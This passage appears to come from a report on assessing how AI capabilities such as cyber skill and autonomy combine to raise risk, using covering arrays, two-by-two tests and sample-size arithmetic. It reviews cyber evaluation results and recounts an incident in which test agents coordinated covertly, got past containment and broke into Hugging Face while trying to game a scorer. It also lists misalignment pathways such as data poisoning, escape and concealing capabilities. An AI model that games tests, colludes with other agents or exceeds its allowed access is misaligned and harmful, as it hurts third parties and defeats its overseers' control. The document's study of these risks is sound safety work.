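With 13 pairs and three questions about each, a developer has 39 questions to answer, which a small group can discuss in a day. The answers are limited by what the group can imagine, but working through the list at least makes a cyber specialist spend a few minutes on persuasion. Wisakanto and colleagues accept what they call "a mediocre answer to the right question" because they prefer broad coverage to depth.

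Pairwise review can miss harms that need three aspects. In their earlier example, reasoning, cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access allow sophisticated attacks only when all three are present, so each of the three pairs would pass review. For combinations of three or more, they recommend cataloguing threats that people already know or can imagine, because there are too many combinations to check one by one.

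Their *bottleneck analysis* offers some protection against the same problem. Assessors raise one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and ask what becomes possible. For the successor, they would keep all the older model's abilities and extend its working time. Because the older abilities all stay in place, the analysis also covers combinations of three or more. Under the additive argument, by contrast, a developer examines working time as if the older abilities were absent.

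Bottleneck analysis can also show where a gradual improvement starts to matter. If the shortest realistic attack takes six hours, increasing the model's working time from one hour to five changes little, but increasing it from five to seven could change a great deal. The method's weakness is that people who are asked an open question, such as what a model could do with more time, tend to name the first few things they think of. The list of pairs is a useful check for anything they missed.

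### Finding the missing ingredient

A developer can also start from a harm, ask what it would require, and trace each requirement to something in the system. Wisakanto and colleagues call this *backward chaining*. In one of their examples, mass manipulation of society requires advanced psychological modelling, which comes from sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour.

To compare two models in this way, the developer writes each hazard scenario as a list of ingredients and marks the ones the older model and its surroundings supplied. If the successor has one new ability, the developer first tests the scenarios that lacked only that ingredient. If it has several, the developer also includes scenarios that lacked two or more, as long as the successor supplies all the missing ones.

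| Hazard scenario | Missing with the older cyber model | Missing with the successor | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled criminal breaks into a company | Nothing | Nothing | Checks whether the old estimate has risen |
| An untrained criminal orders an overnight attack | Long unattended work | Nothing | Tests the whole scenario first |
| The model phones a help desk, obtains a password and attacks from inside | Live speech | Live speech | Leaves it for now |
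| The model stops a factory's machinery overnight | Long unattended work; knowledge of industrial controllers | Knowledge of industrial controllers | Checks again at the next release |

Working backwards overlaps with the search for inability premises, but that search covers only harms that the old safety case mentioned. A developer working backwards can add a harm that nobody had considered when the older model came out. The last row also helps with planning. The factory scenario is still closed, but it is now missing one ingredient instead of two, so the developer has time to prepare a test.

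Anthropic defines one of its main threats in almost exactly this form. Its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which *Autonomy Threat Models* lists as the first autonomy threat model, combines the four conditions described earlier: heavy reliance, extensive access, autonomy and subterfuge. Together, but not individually, these conditions make it plausible that a system could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

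In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it would consider this kind of harm very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were closely involved in reviewing and reworking their output. It would consider the harm highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, much as senior employees do. The likelihood would then depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well people monitored them.

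Claude Opus 4.6, the focus of the report's analysis, already met several of the conditions for this threat. Anthropic's staff used it heavily, sometimes without a human operator, and it was capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours. Anthropic judged that it did not consistently pursue dangerous goals and was not skilled enough at deception. A successor that deceived much better but programmed no better could therefore increase this threat more than one that only programmed better. A developer that ranked successors by overall capability would probably conclude the opposite.

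The threat model is still too broad to test as a single scenario. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August report divides it into eight pathways, including planting hidden flaws in code to help future misaligned models, poisoning the data that trains those models, escaping to outside computers, and undermining decisions in major governments. Each needs a different kind of access. An older model that never handles training data can't poison it, but an equally capable successor might if the company has it prepare that data.

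Developers therefore have to list the ingredients for each scenario separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about properties such as autonomy and access. It treats them as a combination, not as a checklist that every scenario must meet, because people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy. A developer that required autonomy in every scenario would miss the skilled criminal in the first row of the table.

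A list made by working backwards can still be incomplete. Anthropic argues that its eight pathways are sufficient, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the argument unsatisfying, reading it as essentially a claim that the company tried hard to think of pathways and these are the best it could come up with.

Testing is also difficult because someone else may supply a capability that the model lacks. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to evaluate both how capabilities interact and how models interact, using benchmarks, red-teaming and other established methods. Most of their explanation concerns interactions between models. They warn that evaluating models individually may produce underestimates, and cite research in which a coalition of open-source models outperformed single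 fine-tuned models on various tasks.

In the help-desk scenario, neither the older model nor its successor has live speech, but a criminal may be able to connect either one to a separate speech program. The developer should therefore count an ingredient as missing only if users can't easily get it elsewhere. A scenario can also become possible with the older model long after its release, when somebody else publishes the missing ingredient. The developer should then correct the old risk estimate, even if the successor adds nothing.

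Raman and colleagues also recommend that developers treat small capability gains as a reason to look for risk more broadly or in more depth. This is good advice, although their example shows how hard it is to tell which gains are small. They suggest that a 10 percent increase on a single dimension, such as accuracy, could be detectable but less than significant. In the 20-step attack described earlier, increasing the reliability of each step by 10 percent, from 90 to 99 percent, raises the chance of completing the attack from 12 to 82 percent.

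### Covering arrays

Software testers also face too many combinations to test each one, so they often use a *covering array*, a short list of test runs in which every combination of settings for any two factors appears at least once. Stronger arrays do the same for any three, four or more factors.

Suppose an older product let its model work for an hour without a browser or a stored password. The newer product allows twenty hours and adds both. There are eight possible arrangements, but four runs are enough to cover all the pairs:

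| Run | Working time | Browser | Stored password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | No | No |
| 2 | 1 hour | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 20 hours | No | Yes |
| 4 | 20 hours | Yes | No |

For any two columns, the four rows contain all four possible combinations. The reduction in runs, compared with testing every arrangement, grows quickly with the number of factors. Fourteen on/off factors have 16,384 arrangements, but seven runs are enough to cover every combination of settings for any two factors.

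The developer intends to release a product with all three new features, but none of the four runs in the table combines them. If a harm occurs only when the model has the long working time, the browser and the password together, these runs will not reveal it. A developer that uses a covering array should always add a run with every feature switched on.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), which grew out of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides evidence that small combinations are often enough. The study used reports of real failures to count how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one. For example, a medical ventilator could fail when two conditions held together, an altitude setting of zero and a flow rate below a certain level. Among the medical devices studied, single conditions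 triggered 66 percent of the failures, and one or two conditions accounted for 97 percent. For a web browser, the figures were 29 and 76 percent, rising to 95 percent with up to three conditions. None of the failures examined needed more than six.

There are several reasons to doubt that dangerous combinations of AI abilities are as small as the combinations behind software failures. A software failure needs only one thing to go wrong, but a harmful use of AI usually requires many things to go right. Anthropic's threat model has four conditions, not counting the model's goals and the company's monitoring. People who want to cause harm also search for unusual combinations, while the failures in the study came largely from ordinary use and testing. The number of factors also depends on how finely someone divides them. "Attacking computer systems" is one entry in the EU's list but could easily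 be split into five.

AI models also behave differently from one run to the next. A conventional program given the same input usually fails every time or not at all, so one run per row may be enough. If a model misbehaves in 5 percent of runs with a certain combination of settings, the developer needs 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. An array of seven rows would then take 413 runs.

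Covering arrays suit affordances better than capabilities, because a developer can switch off a browser but not a model's ability to plan. The developer can still choose which capabilities each task requires. As with the office tests earlier, a task gives evidence about a combination only if it requires that combination.

The covering idea still helps here, because 26 well-chosen tasks, each requiring the new capability and three of the 13 older ones, can cover all 78 new triples and the 13 pairs. A developer could plausibly build that many. Some would be artificial, though, since few real activities need one particular set of four abilities. A model may also fail such a task because of only one of the four. Tasks drawn from realistic hazard scenarios are usually better evidence, and the array is most useful for showing which combinations those scenarios leave out.

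### Testing two abilities together

The clearest way to measure the effect of a chosen combination is a *two-by-two design*. The developer runs one hazard scenario under four conditions, with each of the two abilities either enabled or restricted. For the successor, the developer might restrict autonomy by stopping the model after an hour and wiping its notes, and restrict cyber skill by withholding specialised tools and using a version with less cyber training.

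Suppose the developer runs 100 trials on practice networks under each condition, and the results match the figures used earlier for the separate models:

| | One hour of work | Twenty hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber skill restricted | 0 break-ins | 1 break-in |
| Cyber skill enabled | 2 break-ins | 23 break-ins |

Twenty hours of work add 1 break-in per 100 attempts without the skill and 21 with it. The difference, 20 percentage points, is the interaction term for this test. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 29 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

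The developer could instead use the older cyber model for the condition with skill but only one hour. This takes less work if the results already exist, but the older model probably differs from the successor in other ways. Running both models is best. If the older model breaks into 2 networks and the successor breaks into 8 within the same hour, something other than autonomy has improved, even if the two models have equal scores on cyber benchmarks. This would be part of Δ, the change in the risk from the capabilities both models have.

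All four conditions need the same end-to-end test, because an interaction can't appear in a test that stops before the abilities have to work together. Component tests still help explain the result. In the 20-step attack, for example, a model that completes each step 90 percent of the time should complete the whole attack about 12 percent of the time if the steps are independent. If it succeeds 40 percent of the time, it is probably noticing and repairing its own failures. If it never succeeds, it may have trouble joining the steps, as the early version of Opus 5 did when it got stuck checking its protein designs.

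A developer can learn more from each end-to-end run by recording how far the model gets. Suppose an older model always fails at step 4 and its successor always fails at step 17. Both have a success rate of zero, but the successor is much closer to completing the attack, and a modest improvement in the next model could be enough. The developer can also start some runs partway through, for example by giving the model a password it would otherwise have to steal.

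### How a test can mislead

A test that is too easy can hide an interaction or reverse its sign. Suppose the practice networks are so poorly defended that a restricted model breaks into 60 percent of them. Adding only skill raises this to 90 percent, only autonomy to 85 percent, and both to 98 percent. The interaction term is 98 − 90 − 85 + 60 = −17 points. It is negative because the score can't go above 100 percent, although it looks as if the two abilities interfere with each other. On a well-defended network, the same model might show a large positive interaction. A test that is too hard also hides any interaction, because every condition scores zero, which makes the interaction term zero. The developer therefore needs targets of varying difficulty.

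Weak *elicitation*, which means failing to draw out what a model can do, is especially damaging in these tests because its effects multiply. Suppose the successor would succeed in 60 percent of runs with good instructions and tools. If poor instructions halve both its chance of finding a flaw and its chance of staying on task, it succeeds in only 15 percent, while a test of either component alone would show only a halving. Weak elicitation can easily happen when a developer reuses a set-up designed for the older model, such as one that clears the model's memory every hour because the older model never worked longer than that.

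According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU code, developers must be at least as good at eliciting a model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it in a given scenario, and must test it with tools and software that match those it is likely to have in use. They may need to adjust computing time, tools and instructions, or train the model further. Evaluators should also have access to a version with the fewest safeguards, since they could otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability. Even so, Wisakanto and colleagues stress that failing to demonstrate a capability does not prove that the model lacks it. Raman and colleagues add that advanced systems may be able to resist fine-tuning to conceal what they can do.

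Restricting an ability cleanly is hard. If the developer trains the successor to forget how to attack networks, it may also damage the model's general programming ability. The model then performs worse on long tasks too, so the condition with autonomy alone scores too low and the interaction looks larger than it is. An incomplete restriction makes the interaction look smaller. For example, if the developer stops the model every hour but forgets to delete its notes, the next session picks up where the last one ended. The number of break-ins with skill and a nominal one-hour limit might then rise from 2 to 15, which would reduce the apparent interaction from 20 points to 7.

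As a check, the developer could limit cyber skill in two ways, by retraining the model and, separately, by removing its tools, and compare the results. The developer could also supply an ability from outside. If the office assistant, which has autonomy but little cyber skill, succeeds once someone gives it a working exploit, then cyber skill was what it lacked. If it still fails, the scenario requires something else that the developer hasn't listed.

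### Why small interactions need large samples

An interaction is harder to measure than the average effect of one ability. Suppose the developer divides N runs equally among the four conditions, and individual results have a standard deviation of σ within each condition.

The *main effect* of autonomy is its average effect across both levels of cyber skill. To estimate it, the developer subtracts the average of the N/2 runs without autonomy from the average of the N/2 runs with it. Each average has a variance of 2σ²/N, so the difference has a variance of 4σ²/N and a standard error of

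2σ/√N

The interaction term uses four separate averages, each from only N/4 runs and each with a variance of 4σ²/N. Adding or subtracting independent averages adds their variances, so the total is 16σ²/N and the standard error is

4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice that of the main effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the developer needs 4² = 16 times as many runs to detect the interaction as reliably as the main effect.

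Suppose autonomy raises the success rate by an average of 20 percentage points, and success rates are close to 50 percent, so σ is about 0.5. The developer needs 196 runs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting an interaction of 10 points would take 3,136 runs. If each run cost $10,000, the budget in Anthropic's protein-design experiment, the total cost would rise from about $2 million to $31 million.

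The required sample depends on how large the interaction is compared with the main effect:

| Size of the interaction | Runs needed, compared with the main effect |
|---|---|
| Twice the main effect | The same number |
| Equal to it | 4 times |
| Half | 16 times |
| A quarter | 64 times |

The first row is important for safety. If a harm is possible only with both abilities, autonomy adds nothing without cyber skill and the full amount with it, so the interaction is exactly twice the main effect. In the practice-network results, autonomy adds 1 point without the skill and 21 with it, so the main effect is 11 and the interaction is 20. Combinations that enable a new route to harm are therefore relatively easy to detect. The factor of 16 applies more to combinations that moderately amplify an existing route, as when autonomy helps skilled criminals a little more than unskilled ones.

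Interactions between three abilities require more test runs to measure, because each extra factor doubles the standard error again. A three-way interaction as large as the main effect needs 16 times as many runs as the main effect does, and one half that size needs 64 times as many. Few developers will be able to measure these interactions directly, which is another reason to choose triples from hazard scenarios instead of searching for them in test results.

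A developer that tests many pairs should also expect false alarms. If none of 13 pairs interacts and each independent test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 49 percent chance of at least one. The developer can easily catch these by repeating the positive tests with new runs. Missing a real interaction is a more serious mistake, and a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting one misses it a fifth of the time. A finding of "no significant interaction" is therefore a poor basis for release unless the developer also reports how large an interaction the test could have missed.

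Raman and colleagues suggest comparing either the average measured increase in risk or the upper end of its confidence interval with a threshold. They recommend a larger sample if the interval includes the threshold. Suppose a developer will accept a success rate of up to 25 percent on the practice networks. The successor's 23 percent is below this, but with 100 runs the interval extends from about 16 to 32 percent, so the developer does not yet have good evidence that the true rate is acceptable.

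For very dangerous scenarios, the acceptable success rate may be close to zero, so a few failures by the model prove little. If the model fails in 30 out of 30 runs, its true success rate could still be almost 10 percent. To lower that upper limit to 1 percent, the developer needs about 300 runs without a success.

The developer can save money by first testing the successor with all its abilities. The release decision depends mainly on how often it succeeds under that condition, and 100 runs there measure the rate as precisely as 400 runs divided equally among all four conditions. If the rate is too high, the developer can use the other conditions to look for a restriction that lowers it. In the practice-network test, limiting the successor to an hour of work reduced the break-ins from 23 to 2, almost as much as restricting its cyber skill did. The developer could therefore consider releasing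 the model with a time limit, as long as users can't get around the limit by saving the model's notes and starting again.

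## Cyber skill combined with autonomy

That test uses invented figures, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have published real results for several successive models. Some come from component tests of cyber skill. Others come from *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself, which requires both cyber skill and autonomy.

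The two abilities probably multiply each other's effects. An intruder usually has to get into one machine, find out what else is on the network, gain more access and move to the next machine, several times over. Cyber skill raises the chance that each step works. A more autonomous model can continue past the point where a person would have had to take over, and can notice a failed step and try something else. As the arithmetic of long chains showed, autonomy helps a skilled model far more than an unskilled one.

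Autonomy also lets criminals run many attacks at once, because they no longer need an operator for each. Suppose a criminal can supervise an older model through 10 attacks a month and 2 percent of them succeed, an average of 0.2 successful attacks a month. A more skilled model that still needs supervision succeeds 10 percent of the time, which raises the average to 1. A model with the old skill that works alone can attempt 200 attacks a month and averages 4 successes. A model with both abilities averages 20. Adding the two separate increases to the starting figure gives only 0.2 + 0.8 + 3.8 = 4.8, less than a quarter of 20. The real gap would probably be smaller, since criminals would run out of easy targets and defenders would learn from the first attacks.

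### Measuring autonomy

The best-known measure of autonomy is the *time horizon*, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. A model with a horizon of 27 hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long, though the model's own running time may be different.

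Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Growth was slower from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling time of 196 days, or about 6.4 months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

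The increase from one hour for the older cyber model to twenty hours for its successor is therefore close to what has happened in under two years. But a developer that compares each model only with the last one would not see a jump of that size. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by about a third in 45 days, the gap between the releases of Mythos 5 and Opus 5. That may seem minor, but a year of growth at this rate makes the horizon about ten times as long.

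The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Developers should be wary of a safety case that depends on a model's horizon being shorter than the time a particular attack would take a person.

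Equal proportional increases in task length can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

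The time horizon also measures more than autonomy. A model that makes fewer mistakes at each step will complete longer tasks even if it is no more persistent. The tasks are largely software work, in which nobody is trying to stop the model. A developer that adds a time-horizon score to a cyber score would therefore count some of the same skill twice, and still wouldn't learn how well the model recovers when a defender locks it out.

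### Finding flaws and exploiting them

"Cyber skill" is also made up of several abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general release, largely because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic described a "striking leap in cyber capabilities" over Opus 4.6, its previous leading model. Mythos Preview could both discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, and a developer that checked only the policy's thresholds would have had no reason to impose it.

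Opus 5, which came out three months later, is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but far behind at turning them into working attacks. Two tests in Anthropic's system card show this most clearly. In the first, OSS-Fuzz, a model has to find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software without hints, then take the attack as far as it can. The test has about 830 starting points in 228 projects. In the second, the model has to build a working exploit from known crashes in Firefox 147. This test has 50 groups of crashes, with five trials each.

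| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: share of targets on which the model at least caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: share of trials with some progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: share of trials with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

Opus 5 would look as dangerous as Mythos 5 to a developer who saw only the first row, but much closer to Opus 4.8 to one who saw only the second.

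The Firefox test also combines an old ability with a new one, because the models start from crashes that an older model, Opus 4.6, found. Opus 4.8 turned these crashes into a working exploit in about one trial in eleven, and Mythos 5 did so in almost nine out of ten. Opus 4.6's findings became much more useful to an attacker although the model itself had not changed. If a developer had judged Opus 4.6 acceptable because a list of crashes is of little use to someone who can't exploit them, these results would weaken that judgement. The danger here is limited, since Firefox 148 fixed the flaws and the test left out some of the browser's defences.

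Anthropic also varied persistence in the Chrome test on which Opus 5 produced 99 exploits. In one version, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the testing software told it to keep trying if it stopped early. Opus 5 passed an average of 9.62 of the 16 stages without encouragement and 10.14 with it, a gain of about 5 percent, so a lack of persistence was not what held it back in this test. Finding out whether persistence helps a skilled model more would require comparing that gain with a weaker model's, but for Opus 4.8 Anthropic reports only the score with encouragement, 5.56.

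The ExploitGym benchmark comes closer to the two-by-two design. It contains 869 real flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and the model has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Anthropic gave each model either two hours or six. With two hours, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5. If the difference between the models is larger with six hours, extra time helps the model that is better at exploitation more, which would be a positive interaction.

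### Whole attacks on simulated networks

CyScenarioBench, a set of tests from the security firm Irregular, requires a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. The model has to choose between routes, recover from errors and deal with simulated employees and monitoring. Anthropic ran nine of the challenges. Sonnet 5 solved 3.3 percent, Opus 4.8 24.4 percent, Opus 5 33.7 percent and Mythos 5 47.0 percent.

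From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the rate of working Firefox exploits rose sixfold, but the rate of completed attacks in these scenarios rose by only about 40%. A component test can therefore show a larger change than the full task does, as well as a smaller one. If every attack had required several difficult exploits, the rate of completed attacks should have risen even faster than the rate of exploits. Opus 4.8 probably failed in most of these scenarios for another reason, such as poor planning or not recovering from mistakes.

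The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges. It allowed 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) for each attempt and compared the results with those of earlier models.

| Range | What it simulates | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network | Completed 8 of 10 attempts | Comparable | Comparable |
| Doing Life | A similar network with basic defences | Got as far as step 22 of 23 | Got as far as step 21 | Got as far as step 21 |
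| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Not completed; 3 of 5 goals at best | Not completed | Completed 3 of 10 attempts |

The institute judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small company networks, although their exploit scores would have predicted a large difference. If an attack required three exploits, each as hard as the ones in the Firefox test, those scores predict that Opus 5 would complete it about 14 percent of the time (0.524³) and Mythos 5 about 69 percent (0.884³).

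The likely explanation is that the ranges contain weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An intruder can get through a network like that without inventing a new exploit for a modern browser. It mostly needs to keep track of a long operation, and Opus 5 is about as good at that as Mythos 5.

The right comparison therefore depends on the hazard scenario. For an attack on up-to-date, well-defended software, Mythos 5 is a generous upper limit for Opus 5. For an attack on a small company with poor security, the two are about equal, and a developer would be wrong to take comfort from Opus 5's weaker exploit scores. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as falling between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 overall, which is accurate as an average but not precise enough to assess either scenario.

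With 8 successes in only 10 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. In its best attempt on Doing Life, Opus 5 got one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. A developer that reported only best attempts would rank Opus 5 above both. On Cooling Tower, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the oldest of the three. The institute draws no strong conclusion about attacks on industrial systems.

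Attacking the ranges is also easier than most real attacks. They are small and undefended, and nobody acts on the alarms they record. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and a stated objective, so it doesn't have to choose a victim or find a way in. On the other hand, the institute thinks a larger token allowance would probably have improved the results. It concludes only that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access.

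The model had both cyber skill and autonomy in all these runs, so they fill only one cell of the two-by-two table and don't show how much of the risk comes from the combination. Repeating them with a much smaller token allowance, for both an older and a newer model, would be a simple way to find out. This would be particularly useful for a model like Mythos 5.1, in which both abilities improved together, because without such a test nobody could tell which improvement led to a better result on a cyber range.

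The ranges also don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the model. Anthropic screens requests to Opus 5 with filters, and it targeted the combination of cyber skill and autonomy by giving extra weight to long agentic tasks when it trained them, because these tasks can enable widespread abuse. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours trying to get past the filters and completed one of the harmful test tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Another, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours and completed none. These results are encouraging, but criminals will have much more time than the testers did.

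### Anthropic's Tier 2

Anthropic also recognises the combination in the way it grades cyber risk. Separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company sorts models into tiers, and Tier 2 requires both autonomy and novel offensive skill. (It uses the word "tier" for requests as well, such as "prohibited use" and "high-risk dual use". Those tiers determine what the filters block.)

Tier 2 requires both autonomy and novel skill, which would be inputs to an AND gate in a fault tree. The warning sign in a successor therefore depends on which of the two the older model lacked. If the older model lacked only autonomy, the sign is a longer time horizon, even when no cyber score has risen. If it lacked only novel skill, better exploit scores matter more.

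High scores on both parts don't prove that a model can combine them. It might need an expert's guidance to discover new kinds of attack, and work alone only when the weaknesses are familiar. The UK ranges test whether a model can work alone through a long operation with common weaknesses, while OSS-Fuzz tests whether it can find new flaws in one piece of software at a time. The most direct evidence for Tier 2 would come from a range that a model can't complete without finding something new.

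### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. They published their report in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

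OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark that Anthropic used for Opus 5. It gave some of them enough computing time to run for days and intended each to work in isolation. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent" and did not plan to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI had switched off Sol's cyber filters for the test.

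On the evening of July 8, an agent found a place to leave messages that other agents could read. More than 50 agents were using it within hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, and by the next afternoon about 700 agents were taking part in an attack on the company. They spread through its internal systems and reached private records. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped running for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

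The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One took over a project from another that had less computing time left, then directed the work of hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that originated with that agent. Agents specialised in different parts of the attack, set up mailboxes, and agreed on ways to pause or veto risky actions. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. But the coordination was far from perfect. In one case an agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when no agent replied.

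The agents' main aim seems to have been to pass the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks began looking for a way to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how this scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI had not turned the scorer on, and the agents already had answers that would have passed, so the break-in did nothing to help them pass.

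The figures in this account are more reliable than the motives it attributes to the agents. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

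### Combination, containment or propensity

Separate tests of cyber skill and autonomy would not have predicted the attack. An ExploitGym score measures how often one agent can exploit one known flaw, and a time horizon measures how often one agent can complete a long task. A developer whose model scored high on both might expect an agent to spend days on its assigned target, but would have no particular reason to expect 700 agents to leave their targets and break into another company.

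That makes the incident look like a clear case of non-additive risk, but it is a single observation in which several possible causes were present at once. The agents were skilled, persistent and numerous, they could communicate, and they were willing to do things they recognised as out of bounds. To show that the combination of skill and persistence mattered, we need some idea of what would have happened without one of them.

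The agents took almost three days to get from the first message to control of a Hugging Face server, and they needed several discoveries to do it. An unskilled agent would not have made those discoveries, and a skilled agent that stopped after an hour would probably not have got far by itself. But limiting each agent's running time might not have prevented the attack, because an agent near the end of its budget could leave its notes for another. A user can get around a time limit in the same way, by saving a model's notes and restarting it, but here the agents did it themselves. Wijk and colleagues also judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. So the interaction involved at least skill, persistence and the number of agents working together, and testing a single agent for the first two would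 have missed part of it.

Comparing the two models adds a little evidence that persistence mattered. The research model's 95 percent share of the attack needs to be compared with its share of the agents that used the message board. The investigators obtained records of 1,074 such agents running on the research model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the rounded shares apply to the 700 attackers, about 62 percent of the research model's agents joined the attack, compared with about 29 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the models may have differed in other ways, such as how long OpenAI let them run, and rounding alone could account for a good part of the difference.

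Weak containment is the most obvious rival explanation. Proper isolation would have prevented this attack, because the agents could not have found each other or reached Hugging Face, whatever their abilities. However, how well a barrier works depends on the abilities of the agents it contains. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the system that later hosted the messages. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations in early July, addressed that weakness and replaced the system with a clean copy, which erased the old messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were communicating again by other means. A barrier that is adequate for an older model can fail for a newer one without anyone weakening it. Researchers told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents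 become more capable.

The other rival explanation is propensity, which also has good evidence behind it. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it, although agents recognised that it was unethical. They had a general tendency to help one another, and one OpenAI researcher pointed out that they had learned to collaborate in some of their training. But agents could refuse. In the online version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one agent recognises that another is acting maliciously and decides not to take part. A model with the same skills that habitually refused in this way would not have carried out the attack.

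The word "persistent" in OpenAI's name for the research model could refer to a capability, being able to work for several days, or to a propensity, carrying on for several days after concluding that a task is impossible. This ambiguity makes persistence hard to separate from autonomy. A developer can limit the capability by restricting time or tools, but would have to change the propensity through training.

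The interaction remains under either rival explanation, because the harm from a propensity depends on the model's skill. In Anthropic's monitoring, Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of responses, about the same rate as Mythos 5. In one milder example, an early version of Opus 5 lost access to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A model with the same propensity but better exploitation skills might have succeeded by attacking the service. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially every measure, but still found its rare misbehaviour very concerning because the model was so good at cyberattacks. If a new model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time, its expected harm is five times as high.

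The timing also suggests that weak containment and the agents' propensity to exploit it were not enough to cause the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so both factors were present for weeks before the attack. The new factor in July was a very large number of agents with long budgets, working on offensive tasks that were often impossible. However, the investigators did not examine the earlier incidents and could not rule out that agents had used the message board against other targets.

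It is less clear what OpenAI had assessed beforehand. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour had developed in training. The review in early July dealt with one part of the problem, the route by which agents had gained administrator access, but the restarted agents didn't need that access to communicate. The test measured each agent's skill at its own task. A research model that a company doesn't plan to release may also miss the assessments that a release would trigger, even though it can do harm during testing. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, who studies such risks for a living, admits they didn't expect the attack.

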